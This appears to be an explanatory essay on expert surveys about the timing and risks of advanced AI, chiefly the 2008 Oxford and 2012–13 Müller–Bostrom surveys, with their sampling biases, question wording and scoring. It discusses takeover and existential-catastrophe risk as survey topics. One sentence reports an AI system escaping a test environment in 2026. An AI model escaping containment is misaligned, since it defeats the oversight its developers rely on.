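# The 2008 Oxford and 2012–13 Müller–Bostrom surveys on AI: what respondents predicted and how it compares with later evidence

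## Background: why the surveys were made and how forecasts are scored

Two surveys from the University of Oxford, one in July 2008 and one in 2012–13, recorded what academics expected from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported how participants at a conference rated the chances of various disasters before 2100, including mass deaths caused by superintelligent AI. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about 549 people in four groups of AI experts when machines would match people in most professions, how fast progress would be after that, and whether humanity would gain or lose by it. They got 170 replies. Enough time has passed to compare some of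 the two surveys' answers with events, but others concern 2075 or 2100.

### One institute, two surveys

Both surveys came out of the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. He recruited philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists to work on "big picture questions about humanity's future", as the institute put it in its closing statement. It was set up for three years but lasted nineteen. It closed on 16 April 2024, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew its staff's contracts. Anders Sandberg recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that in its early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides the director. He worked there on human enhancement and on brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain's structure into software.

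The 2008 survey came out of a conference of specialists on global catastrophic risks, which the institute hosted in Oxford from 17 to 20 July, around the time a book of essays on the same theme appeared. AI was a minor topic. The Oxford Martin School's *Conference* notice lists subjects including nuclear terrorism, comets, pandemics, nanotechnology and the insurance industry but does not mention AI, although Sandberg remembers it as one of several subjects under discussion. During the meeting, he and Bostrom circulated an informal questionnaire that asked for best guesses about eight causes of mass death, including superintelligent AI. They also invited participants to name further risks and suggest what policymakers should do, but did not ask when superintelligent AI might arrive.

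By 2012 the institute's priorities had changed. In 2009 Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became a separate book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). Vincent Müller, a philosopher who taught in Thessaloniki and organized conferences on the philosophy and theory of AI, had meanwhile joined the institute through an Oxford program on future technology. He and Bostrom wrote the questionnaire partly as research for the book, and they told recipients this in the invitation.

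Müller and Bostrom also wanted good data on how expert opinion divided, which nobody had. Some people worried that machines would overtake humans within decades, while others dismissed the idea as science fiction. Earlier polls had reached small or special groups and sometimes had methodological problems. Müller and Bostrom also wanted to see whether answers changed over time, so they kept their questions similar to those of earlier polls and suggested that someone repeat the questionnaire later. They asked only a few questions in the hope that more people would reply. To avoid loaded terms such as "artificial general intelligence", they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

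### AI in 2008 and 2012

In 2008 AI succeeded only at narrow tasks. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and specialized programs traded shares, controlled opponents in video games and flagged fraudulent payments. No program could hold an open-ended conversation or reliably name the objects in an ordinary photograph. This had begun to change by 2012. IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, and in October 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Müller and Bostrom sent out their first survey invitations the following month. Probably few recipients guessed that AlexNet's method, training large neural networks on many examples, would lead to the language models of the 2020s.

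Most of the field paid little attention to human-level AI as a goal. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the history of AI forecasting for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found that after about 1973 few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered the failed optimism of the 1950s and 1960s. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) wrote in *How long until human-level AI* that the aim took up only a fraction of the field's efforts. Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of AI, refused to fill in the 2012–13 questionnaire and called it biased and "a waste of time". There was some reason to take his opinion seriously, since Muehlhauser judged his 1965 attack on the AI methods of that decade largely correct. The computer scientist Stephen Muggleton attributed the fear of AI mainly to the sales of books and films, in a remark included in PT-AI's *Questionnaire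 Experts Comments*.

### Earlier polls

Others had asked about AI before the Oxford researchers did. The table lists four polls taken between 1972 and 2009. The Turing test, in the last row, is a conversation in which a machine has to pass for a human.

| Poll | Who answered | Event to date | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 British and American computer scientists in or near machine intelligence | A computing system with intelligence at adult human level | 27% within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, 42% later |
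| AI@50, 2006 | Participants at a Dartmouth College conference (123 votes) | Machines able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 23 votes for within 50 years, 50 for later, 50 for never |
| Klein, 2007 | 888 people in an informal online poll | AI surpassing human-level intelligence | About half before 2050 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 attendees of a conference on artificial general intelligence | AI passing the Turing test | Median dates: 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 |

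The 1972 percentages come from Muehlhauser. Müller and Bostrom print different figures under the heading "percentage", but these add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. Donald Michie, the British AI researcher who published this first poll, also reported answers to a question about the risk of machines ultimately taking over human affairs. About half of the computer scientists who answered it called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

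The four events differ considerably, and so do the people surveyed. Even "Turing test" can mean anything from five minutes of chat to a much more rigorous examination, according to *AGI-09 Survey*, a review by AI Impacts, a research project on AI timelines. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) describe the AI@50 voters as academics who mostly did not work on general intelligence; four in ten of them chose "never". Their own 21 respondents, at AGI-09, came from a conference on building it, and AI Impacts considers that group highly selected for optimism. The difference between the 2006 and 2009 answers may be due more to who was asked than to anything that happened between the two surveys.

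Müller and Bostrom also remarked that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when one asks. If their own respondents were following this habit, the answers would be of little use for predicting AI. The polls support the remark only weakly. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that the median answer in 1972 was fifty years, further off than in nearly all later surveys. The AGI-09 respondents put their 50% date 31 years ahead. In January 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom polled 35 people at another Oxford conference. Their median 50% date for human-level machine intelligence was 2050, or 39 years ahead.

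The 25-year pattern may come from statements that individuals chose to publish, which are a different kind of evidence. Muehlhauser traced about 70% of a collection of 65 such forecasts to three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews from 2011–12. People who volunteer a date in public probably expect the event fairly soon.

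### What the authors claimed for their results

Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the 2008 figures "with a grain of salt". They had excluded blank answers, some of which may have meant a probability of zero, and this could have pushed the medians up. They also expected psychological biases to have affected the guesses. One is the availability heuristic, the tendency to rate as likely whatever comes easily to mind, as catastrophe does after four days of talks about it. Another is unpacking, in which people often assign a danger more total probability when its parts are listed separately.

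Müller and Bostrom were equally modest about dates. They wrote that they aimed to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to obtain well-founded predictions. But they did conclude that if experts think superintelligence is likely within decades and quite possibly bad for humanity, someone should study its effects in advance. This argument doesn't depend on accurate dates. They also offered a version that doesn't depend on the survey, since they knew of no compelling reason to expect progress to stop or to expect superintelligent systems to be good for people.

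Sandberg went further in 2024, arguing that such surveys mainly show how little experts agree, and that there is good reason to doubt both individual and pooled answers as forecasts. He still thought the field's attitudes were worth recording. But many later readers have quoted the numbers as predictions, so it is fair to assess their accuracy.

### Reading a forecast

Surveys usually summarize answers with a median, which is the middle answer, or a mean, which is the arithmetic average. If five people answer 2030, 2035, 2040, 2050 and 3000, the median is 2040 and the mean is 2231. If the last person had answered 2060 instead, the median would still be 2040, but the mean would be 2043. This difference matters for the 2012–13 survey because respondents could pick any year up to 5000. They could also tick "never", which cannot be included in a mean. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers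 out of their averages.

Their question on timing asked each respondent for the years by which HLMI would exist with a probability of 10%, 50% and 90%. Suppose someone answers 2025, 2045 and 2090. This person gives a 40% chance to the years between 2025 and 2045, another 40% to the years between 2045 and 2090, and 10% to a later date or never. If 2025 passes without HLMI, the forecast has not failed, because the respondent gave that outcome a 90% chance. But the chance of HLMI by 2045 drops from 50% to 40/90, or about 44%, because 40 of the remaining 90 percentage points fall before 2045.

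Three of the four polls in the table lack this structure because their respondents gave one date or a range of years and no probability. Someone who answered "20 years" in 1972 was wrong, but we can't tell how badly, because nobody recorded how confident they were. In the 2008 survey, Sandberg and Bostrom fixed the date, 2100, and asked for the probability, which is the reverse of the 2012–13 survey.

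### Scoring a forecast

Probability forecasts can be judged on their calibration and on how informative they are. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the frequency of the events. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 200 days, it should rain on about 140 of them. But a well-calibrated forecaster may still know very little. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

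A scoring rule rewards forecasters for calibration and for telling likely cases from unlikely ones. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not; a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. A person who believes the probability is *q* but states *p* can expect a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe.

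The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. As with the Brier score, lower is better, and forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they really believe. A forecast of 80% scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not. The two rules treat small probabilities differently, and most estimates of catastrophe are small. If one forecaster gives a disaster a 5% chance, another gives it 0.5%, and it happens, their Brier scores are close, at 0.90 and 0.99, but their logarithmic scores are 3.0 and 5.3. A forecaster who had called the disaster impossible would get a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic score.

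Neither rule can show from one event whether a forecaster is calibrated, because calibration is a property of a series of forecasts, and an event with a 10% chance does happen one time in ten. Even a short series provides little evidence. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 20 independent events, there is a 12% chance (0.9 to the power of 20) that none of them will occur, which would make the forecasts look too high.

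Having many respondents does not help with this, because they all forecast the same event. The arrival of HLMI would count as only one trial, even if 170 people forecast it. The three dates each person gave add little, since they also concern that event.

A single outcome can still favor one forecaster over another. If the first gave an event a 40% chance and the second gave it 10%, its occurrence favors the first by four to one, but its absence favors the second by only 1.5 to one (90% to 60%). The imbalance is greater for rare disasters. If one person gave a catastrophe by 2100 a 5% chance and another gave it 0.5%, its occurrence would favor the higher figure by ten to one, but reaching 2100 without it would favor the lower figure by only about 1.05 to one (99.5% to 95%).

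## Who answered: the samples and their biases

Neither Oxford survey drew a random sample of any profession, so the medians are evidence about a wider group only if the respondents resemble the rest of that group. Sandberg and Bostrom gave their 2008 form to people attending a conference. Müller and Bostrom chose four groups, two of which had attended events that the pair had organized or hosted.

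### The 2008 conference

Sandberg and Bostrom do not report how many people completed the 2008 survey, how many could have completed it, or the respondents' professions. The only clue to the sample size is an appendix of plots with one grey dot per answer, which is not enough to calculate a response rate.

The talks give some idea of who was in the room. Over the four days, 24 speakers gave 21 talks. Most of the speakers came from fields far from AI, such as astronomy, virology, arms control, insurance, climate science and particle physics. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the only talk about AI, on the last morning, and was the only speaker who worked mainly on AI. He belonged to what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Other AI researchers may have attended without speaking, but at a meeting on these subjects they were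 probably few.

The 2008 figures for AI are mostly guesses by people whose expertise lay elsewhere. These people had also chosen to spend several days on global disasters, so they probably rated such disasters as more likely than their colleagues would have. It is hard to tell how much this affected the answers on AI, since a comet specialist may have come to Oxford worried about comets but with no particular view on superintelligent machines.

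Omitting blank answers could change the medians a good deal. Suppose seven people put the chance of some disaster at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and three others leave the line empty. The median of the seven answers is 5%. If the other three meant zero, the median of all ten is 1.5%. Sandberg and Bostrom do not report how many blanks there were, so readers can't make this correction.

### The four groups of 2012–13

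Müller and Bostrom documented their sample much better. Where they had individual addresses, they e-mailed each person a unique link so that outsiders could not easily take part. They also sent two reminders.

The first group, PT-AI, consisted of the 88 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller had organized in Thessaloniki in October 2011. They received the questionnaire more than a year later. Most were theorists who did no technical work, and many distrusted large claims about easy progress. Hubert Dreyfus gave a keynote. The speakers were a fairly even mix of philosophers, computer scientists and others, according to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*. About 15 of the 88 had come for a workshop on philosophy and the web, and some of that group did not reply.

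The artificial general intelligence (AGI) group had a very different outlook. Its members were convinced that AI research should return to the goal of general intelligence, meaning broad abilities like a person's. Most did technical work. The group consisted of 111 people who attended two linked meetings on AGI in Oxford in December 2012. Müller and Bostrom organized one of the meetings, hosted the other, and announced the poll there.

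The other two groups had no such tie to the surveyors. EETN, the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, admits only published researchers and had about 250 members. Müller and Bostrom could not get members' individual addresses, so they wrote to the mailing list in April 2013 and never learned which members replied. The last group, TOP100, consisted of the hundred most cited living authors in AI, taken from Microsoft's academic search engine. Its members worked mostly on technical AI, were older than the average academic, and included many Americans. The letter to them asked even those who thought the exercise "futile or misguided" to reply.

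The table gives the replies and the median dates for HLMI, defined in the survey as a machine that can do most human professions.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Share of all replies | Median year for a 10% / 50% / 90% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 25% | 2023 / 2048 / 2080 |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 42% | 2022 / 2040 / 2065 |
| EETN | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 15% | 2020 / 2050 / 2093 |
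| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 29% | 17% | 2024 / 2050 / 2070 |
| All | 170 of about 549 | 31% | 100% | 2022 / 2040 / 2075 |

People who knew the surveyors replied more often. The two conference groups made up 36% of those invited but supplied 68% of the answers (115 of 170). The AGI group alone made up 20% of those invited and supplied 42% of the answers. The Greek association made up 46% of those invited but supplied 15% of the answers.

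The 170 replies came from somewhat fewer than 170 people. Several people belonged to more than one group and received the questionnaire only once, but Müller and Bostrom counted their answers in each group.

Of the replies, 107 came from computer scientists, 20 from philosophers and 14 from psychologists or cognitive scientists. On a scale from 0 to 9, respondents rated their expertise at 6.26 on average in technical AI work and 5.85 on the survey's own questions. Nobody measured their forecasting skill. Muehlhauser, who then directed MIRI, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that AI scientists are experts at building practical systems but have a mixed record at predicting progress.

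### What pooling does to the dates

The survey's headline result, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, matches the median of the AGI group. The medians of the other three groups are 2048, 2050 and 2050. Pooling all the answers weights each group by the number of people who replied, so the AGI group counted about two and a half times as much as TOP100.

Other weights give a later date. The plain average of the four medians is 2047, and weighting them by the number of people invited gives 2048. An average of medians is only a rough substitute for the median of reweighted answers, but the exact calculation requires the individual replies. Müller and Bostrom promised to post these online, but the results page on the PT-AI conference website now has only a reference to their paper.

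Respondents' preference for round numbers probably explains part of the gap. If many pick 2040 or 2050 and few pick a year in between, the median of a mixed group will tend to be one of those two years, and a modest change in the mix can move it by a decade. The gap is smaller for the 10% and 90% dates, where averaging the group medians gives 2022 and 2077, compared with 2022 and 2075 in the pooled data.

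A shift of seven or eight years is also small compared with the respondents' uncertainty. Even in the AGI group, the median 90% date is 43 years after the median 10% date. In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom put the 50% date at "around 2040-2050", which covers all four groups and is a fairer summary than 2040. Pooling the groups has a bigger effect on the question about harm, where the AGI group's average probability of existential catastrophe was three times that of TOP100.

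The original paper is a more reliable source for the TOP100 dates than AI Impacts, which lists them as 2022, 2040 and 2075. Those are the figures for all respondents, and they make the most cited researchers look ten years more optimistic at the 50% mark than they were. AI Impacts also gives the PT-AI response rate as 43%, but 43 is the number of replies, not the percentage.

Muehlhauser used only the TOP100 answers in his 2014 article, which removes the AGI enthusiasts but leaves only 29 people. Even if they were a random sample of eminent researchers, the median for that population would be uncertain. There would be about a 97% chance that it lay between the ninth-earliest and twenty-first-earliest answers. Muehlhauser added that he and Bostrom both expected HLMI later than AI scientists tended to, which weakens any suspicion that Bostrom picked groups that would confirm his own dates.

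The members of TOP100 were unusually senior and well cited, but this may not have affected their dates much. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports a 2016 survey of AI researchers, found that a respondent's region predicted their dates, but seniority and citation count did not. Respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and North Americans in 74, under a stricter definition in which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers. Müller and Bostrom recruited at conferences in Greece and England, from a Greek association, and from a citation list with many Americans on it, so they probably heard from few researchers in Asia. If the regional difference already existed in 2012, a sample with more researchers from Asia would have given earlier dates, the opposite of the effect of correcting for the AGI group.

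### The people who did not answer

About 380 of the 549 people invited never replied. People who think HLMI is impossible or a confused idea had an obvious reason to ignore the questionnaire, and Müller and Bostrom took Dreyfus's refusal as characteristic of this attitude. He thought that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and overlooked what he called "the failure of all work in AI". If many others didn't reply for the same reason, the survey's dates for HLMI are earlier than the groups it covered would have given as a whole.

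To check for non-response bias, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal e-mail to answer. They left out the AGI group because it seemed biased in the opposite direction, and EETN because they could not tell who had replied. Three of the 28 answered, one from PT-AI and two from TOP100.

The paper gives these three people's dates only as differences from their groups' means and medians, but the dates can be calculated from these. The two late respondents from TOP100 averaged 2015 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2025 for 50% and 2030 for 90%, far earlier than their colleagues. The late respondent from PT-AI gave 2031 for 10% and a date in the 2240s for 90%. The two printed differences for this person's 50% date are inconsistent, probably because of a misprint. One implies 2083 and the other 2103, both decades later than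 the group's median of 2048.

Müller and Bostrom reported finding no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later than respondents did, but warned that the sample was too small for confidence. The warning deserves more weight than the finding, because 25 of the 28 people still did not answer when pressed by personal e-mail, and committed skeptics are likely to be among them. The three who did answer may simply have been busy the first time.

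In TOP100, about 15 of the 29 respondents gave 2050 or an earlier year as their 50% date for HLMI. The share of the whole group who would have done so could be anywhere from about 15%, if all 71 non-respondents expected HLMI later, to about 86%, if none did. Neither extreme is plausible, but two extra replies do very little to narrow the range.

### Do people who build AI expect it too soon?

Even if everyone had replied, the groups' forecasts might lean early because of who enters the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that, among people who know equally much about AI, those who are more optimistic about technology in general are more likely to make a career in AI and, within AI, to choose AGI. The average forecast in each field will then be earlier than that of equally well-informed people picked at random, even if every researcher reasons sensibly. The argument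 holds only to the extent that forecasts depend on personal judgment rather than an explicit method that others can check, but forecasts of human-level AI depend heavily on judgment.

AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares public predictions from a collection assembled by MIRI. Among those made since 2000, the median date for human-level AI was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. AI Impacts inferred from these gaps that AGI researchers have a bias of up to about two decades relative to other AI researchers, and that AI researchers have a bias of perhaps several more decades relative to outsiders. The groups were small, with 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, and six each of futurists and others.

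Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, listed two possible explanations for the gap besides selection. AGI researchers may underestimate how long their own projects will take, as people commonly do. Or they may be right, because they are close enough to the work to see progress before others learn of it. That would be a reason to trust AGI researchers more than their colleagues, while selection and underestimation are reasons to discount their dates. Grace checked whether the shape of the predictions could distinguish between the three explanations and found that all of them roughly fitted the data.

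The 2012–13 answers support only a modest version of the claim. The AGI group's median was eight to ten years earlier than those of the other groups, about half the 18-year gap in the public predictions. The rest of that gap may arise because people who publish forecasts are a further self-selected group. The survey shows no sign of the larger bias, between AI researchers and outsiders. PT-AI is the closest to a group of outsiders, since most of its members did no technical work and many were critics, but its median of 2048 was slightly earlier than the 2050 of the two technical groups. However, half of PT-AI did not reply, and philosophers who attend a conference on AI are not typical outsiders.

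Recent forecasts have mostly been too slow, the opposite of the error AI Impacts feared. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have proven records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and for the most part only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, by a little. This ordering fits Grace's third explanation, that people near the work see more of it. It is weak evidence about the 2012–13 dates, though, because when progress is fast, the most optimistic group will score well regardless of what it knows. It does show that an unrepresentative sample can be more accurate than a representative one. Correcting the AGI group's weight therefore gives a better picture of what the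 field believed in 2012–13 but may produce a worse forecast.

### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, challenged Bostrom's survey evidence with a new poll. The AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it honors for significant contributions, usually over ten years or more. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% "never".

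Etzioni added the last two answers together and argued that, for 92.5% of the fellows, superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. Some respondents were thinking of a distant date. One wrote "Centuries most likely. But not never", a comment quoted in BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*. The state of the technology gave them reason to think so. Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, described a contest in which Etzioni's institute offered $50,000 for a program that could pass an eighth-grade science exam. Thousands of teams entered, and none scored above 60% on the multiple-choice questions. Etzioni told Carmichael that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years and more, but was not urgent.

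The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in November 2016 with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about danger, although his article's subtitle said that few experts consider AI a threat to humanity. Müller and Bostrom had asked, and more than half of the TOP100 respondents gave at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll but was still worried, since a danger can be serious even if it is decades away. Bostrom's book did not depend on early dates either, and in it he wrote that the median survey answers gave too little probability to late arrival.

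Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two polls agree, and the TOP100 figures support this. The group's median estimates were a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050 and a 50% chance of superintelligence within 30 years after HLMI. Someone with those views in 2016 would have ticked "more than 25 years".

The polls differ more on "never". A quarter of the AAAI fellows chose it for superintelligence, while only 4% of the 2012–13 respondents said HLMI would never reach a 50% probability. Superintelligence is a more demanding target than HLMI, which may fully explain the difference. But the AAAI's name on the invitation may also have drawn answers from skeptics who would have ignored a letter from Bostrom.

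Etzioni responded the day the reply appeared. He stood by his data, writing that "time will tell", and apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

As of December 2026, one of the four answers can be checked. The ten-year period ended in March 2026 without superintelligence, so all 80 fellows were right to reject it. The next period runs to March 2041, and several prominent forecasters now expect superintelligence well before then. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Ege Erdil puts the chance at around 20%. Patel himself now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up that also covers many skeptics. *‘I was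 seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that experts think it may arrive as soon as 2027. Journalists and bloggers chose which people to feature, so these forecasters are not a random sample, and neither was the AGI group. But if superintelligence does arrive by March 2041, the six fellows who chose 10 to 25 years will have been right and the other 74 wrong.

Etzioni still disagrees with those who fear AI most, but he shares some of their policy views. In *Etzioni on AI*, Etzioni (2026) described a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark. They disagreed about whether an AI system's escape from a test environment at OpenAI that summer was a case of rogue AI or of human error, but agreed that self-regulation by companies won't work and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

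Etzioni's poll, like most polls before 2010, did not record how confident respondents were, so even if superintelligence arrived early, we could not tell how badly each AAAI fellow had misjudged its timing.

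## How the wording shaped the answers

Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire recorded how confident respondents were. All the questions were on one web page with a single submit button, so respondents could read the last one, on whether high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be good or bad for humanity, before giving any dates.

### The 2012–13 form, question by question

The form began with the definition of HLMI. Müller and Bostrom based it on what a machine can do, because it is unclear what counts as intelligence and whether anyone can measure it on a single scale. They wanted to avoid loaded terms, including "artificial intelligence", but the form was titled "Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence". The letter to the TOP100 group also gave the full title of Bostrom's book, which includes the word "Dangers", so recipients could easily guess that the surveyors took the dangers seriously.

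Respondents first ticked boxes, from a list of 17, to show which research approaches they thought might contribute most to HLMI. Müller and Bostrom meant this question to prime respondents to think about what HLMI would require before predicting when it would arrive, and hoped this would improve the predictions. They found no relevant correlation between the approaches people favored and when they expected HLMI. This doesn't show whether the question itself changed the predictions, because every respondent received it. To test that, they would have had to omit the question for a random half of the sample.

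One of the 17 boxes read "No method will ever contribute to this aim", and about 30 people (17.8%) ticked it. But only two people ticked "never" on the next question, about when HLMI would have a 10% chance of existing. Unless many of the 30 skipped that question, most of them rejected every method and then gave a year. Perhaps they meant that no single method would be enough. Some respondents probably did not read the form as literally as intended.

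The second question asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI existing, and they could answer "never" to each. They were to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which excludes events like nuclear war. Someone who gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2075 on that assumption, but sees a 10% chance that a disaster will end research first, thinks HLMI by 2075 is only 81% likely overall. Respondents were not told whether a deliberate ban on AI research would count as a disruption. Science has continued so far, despite a pandemic, so the assumption has held for every predicted date that has already passed.

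Seven people ticked "never" for the 50% date and 28 did for the 90% date. The published medians apparently leave these answers out, as the means do. Leaving out seven of 170 answers makes little difference, but 28 is one in six. If "never" counts as later than any year, the median 90% date for all 170 replies is the year by which about 60% of the dated answers fall, rather than 50%. The published figure of 2075 is therefore somewhat too early as a summary of the whole sample.

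The last two questions told respondents to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist". The third asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within 30 years of HLMI. The fourth asked them to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Respondents who thought HLMI impossible had to answer as if it were coming, and their answers counted as much as anyone else's. The resulting probabilities have no calendar date and apply only if someone builds HLMI. A respondent who was 80% sure that HLMI would ever exist and gave catastrophe 10% would put the overall chance of an HLMI catastrophe at 8%.

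Müller and Bostrom discuss the answers to the fourth question under the heading "The impact of superintelligence", but the question asked about HLMI. A respondent who expected machines to reach human level and stay there could have been thinking of unemployment rather than superintelligence.

The five boxes may also have influenced the numbers. A respondent with no opinion could have split the total evenly, giving 20% to each outcome and so 40% to the two bad ones. The average answers for the whole sample all lie between 13% and 28%, as one would expect if many people did something like this, or if strong and opposite views canceled out. The TOP100 group did not split evenly, giving on average 40% to "on balance good" and 8% to catastrophe.

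### What "most professions" could mean

Müller and Bostrom conceded that they should perhaps have said what they meant by "most", and whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. In a country with 100 professions, where the ten largest employ 60% of workers, a machine that could do only those ten would do the work of most people but only a tenth of the professions. A machine that could do only 60 of the smaller ones would cover most professions but do the work of fewer than half of workers. "Most" could also mean anything from 51% to nearly all.

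The phrase "at least as well as a typical human" was also hard to interpret. One expert objected that it was impossible to say what a typical human is, and answered only after some persuasion. Taken literally, the phrase sets a very low standard for skilled work, because a typical human cannot perform surgery or fly an airliner. Most respondents probably compared the machine with a typical member of each profession, but the questionnaire did not include that instruction. Many of those who added comments mentioned the difficulty of formulating good questions, while far fewer mentioned the difficulty of prediction.

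AI Impacts shared this concern when it designed the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022 and 2023. According to its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts changed the definition partly because it feared people had taken the old one to mean a fairly low level of performance. The new wording required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than workers. It also told respondents to consider whether such machines were feasible, not whether they would be adopted, and to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

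The stricter definition should produce later dates. Among the 2016 respondents who answered in the same format as in 2012–13, the median 50% date was 2057, 17 years later than Müller and Bostrom's 2040, although rapid progress in AI between the surveys might have been expected to bring the date closer. But the 2016 survey also drew on a different group of people, recruited from two machine learning conferences with no special interest in general intelligence, so we can't tell how much of the 17-year difference is due to the definition.

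### Asking for years or for probabilities

Müller and Bostrom fixed the probabilities and asked for years, but a surveyor can also fix the years and ask for probabilities. AI Impacts (2022) used both methods in the 2022 ESPAI form. One version asked how many years it would be until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of existing. The other asked how likely HLMI was to exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with consistent beliefs should give equivalent answers to both, so someone who answers "20 years" for a 50% chance should also answer "50%" for 20 years.

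Real respondents gave different answers depending on the question format in the 2023 survey that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. A random half of the 2,778 participants had to name years, and the other half had to name probabilities. The first group's answers put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years ahead, while the second group's put it 34 years ahead. Because the formats were assigned at random, the two halves should have held much the same views, so the format is the likely cause of the gap.

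The same pattern appeared in 2016, though weaker. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* includes a regression of the logarithm of each person's median number of years until HLMI. The coefficient for naming years is −0.34, so people who named probabilities put HLMI about 1.4 times as far away (e to the power of 0.34). The standard error is 0.17, so the true ratio could plausibly be anything from 1 to 2. The 2016 team found format effects in all its timing questions and in its pilot studies.

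The question format may influence the answers. Asking for the year of a 90% chance implies that the chance will get that high, so a doubter must either name a date or reject the premise. Someone asked for the chance in 10, 20 and 40 years can answer 5%, 10% and 20% without ever saying when it would reach half. Another possible explanation for the gap between the two formats' answers is that many researchers have no settled forecast. The essay *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* treats that gap as the clearest evidence that most of them lack clear and consistent predictions.

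In this example, the analyst has to estimate the doubter's 50% date. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgment. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents directly for the 50% year and took the median, so they needed no curves for their headline date.

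The median of respondents' 50% dates can differ from the date when their average probability reaches 50%, even when the underlying answers are the same. Suppose three people give 50% dates of 2035, 2040 and 2100. The median is 2040. But if they put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 60%, 50% and 5%, the average is 38%, and the averaged curve reaches 50% some years later. Comparing Müller and Bostrom's 2040 with an ESPAI date therefore compares a median of individual dates with a date taken from an averaged probability curve.

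### How much later might 2040 have been?

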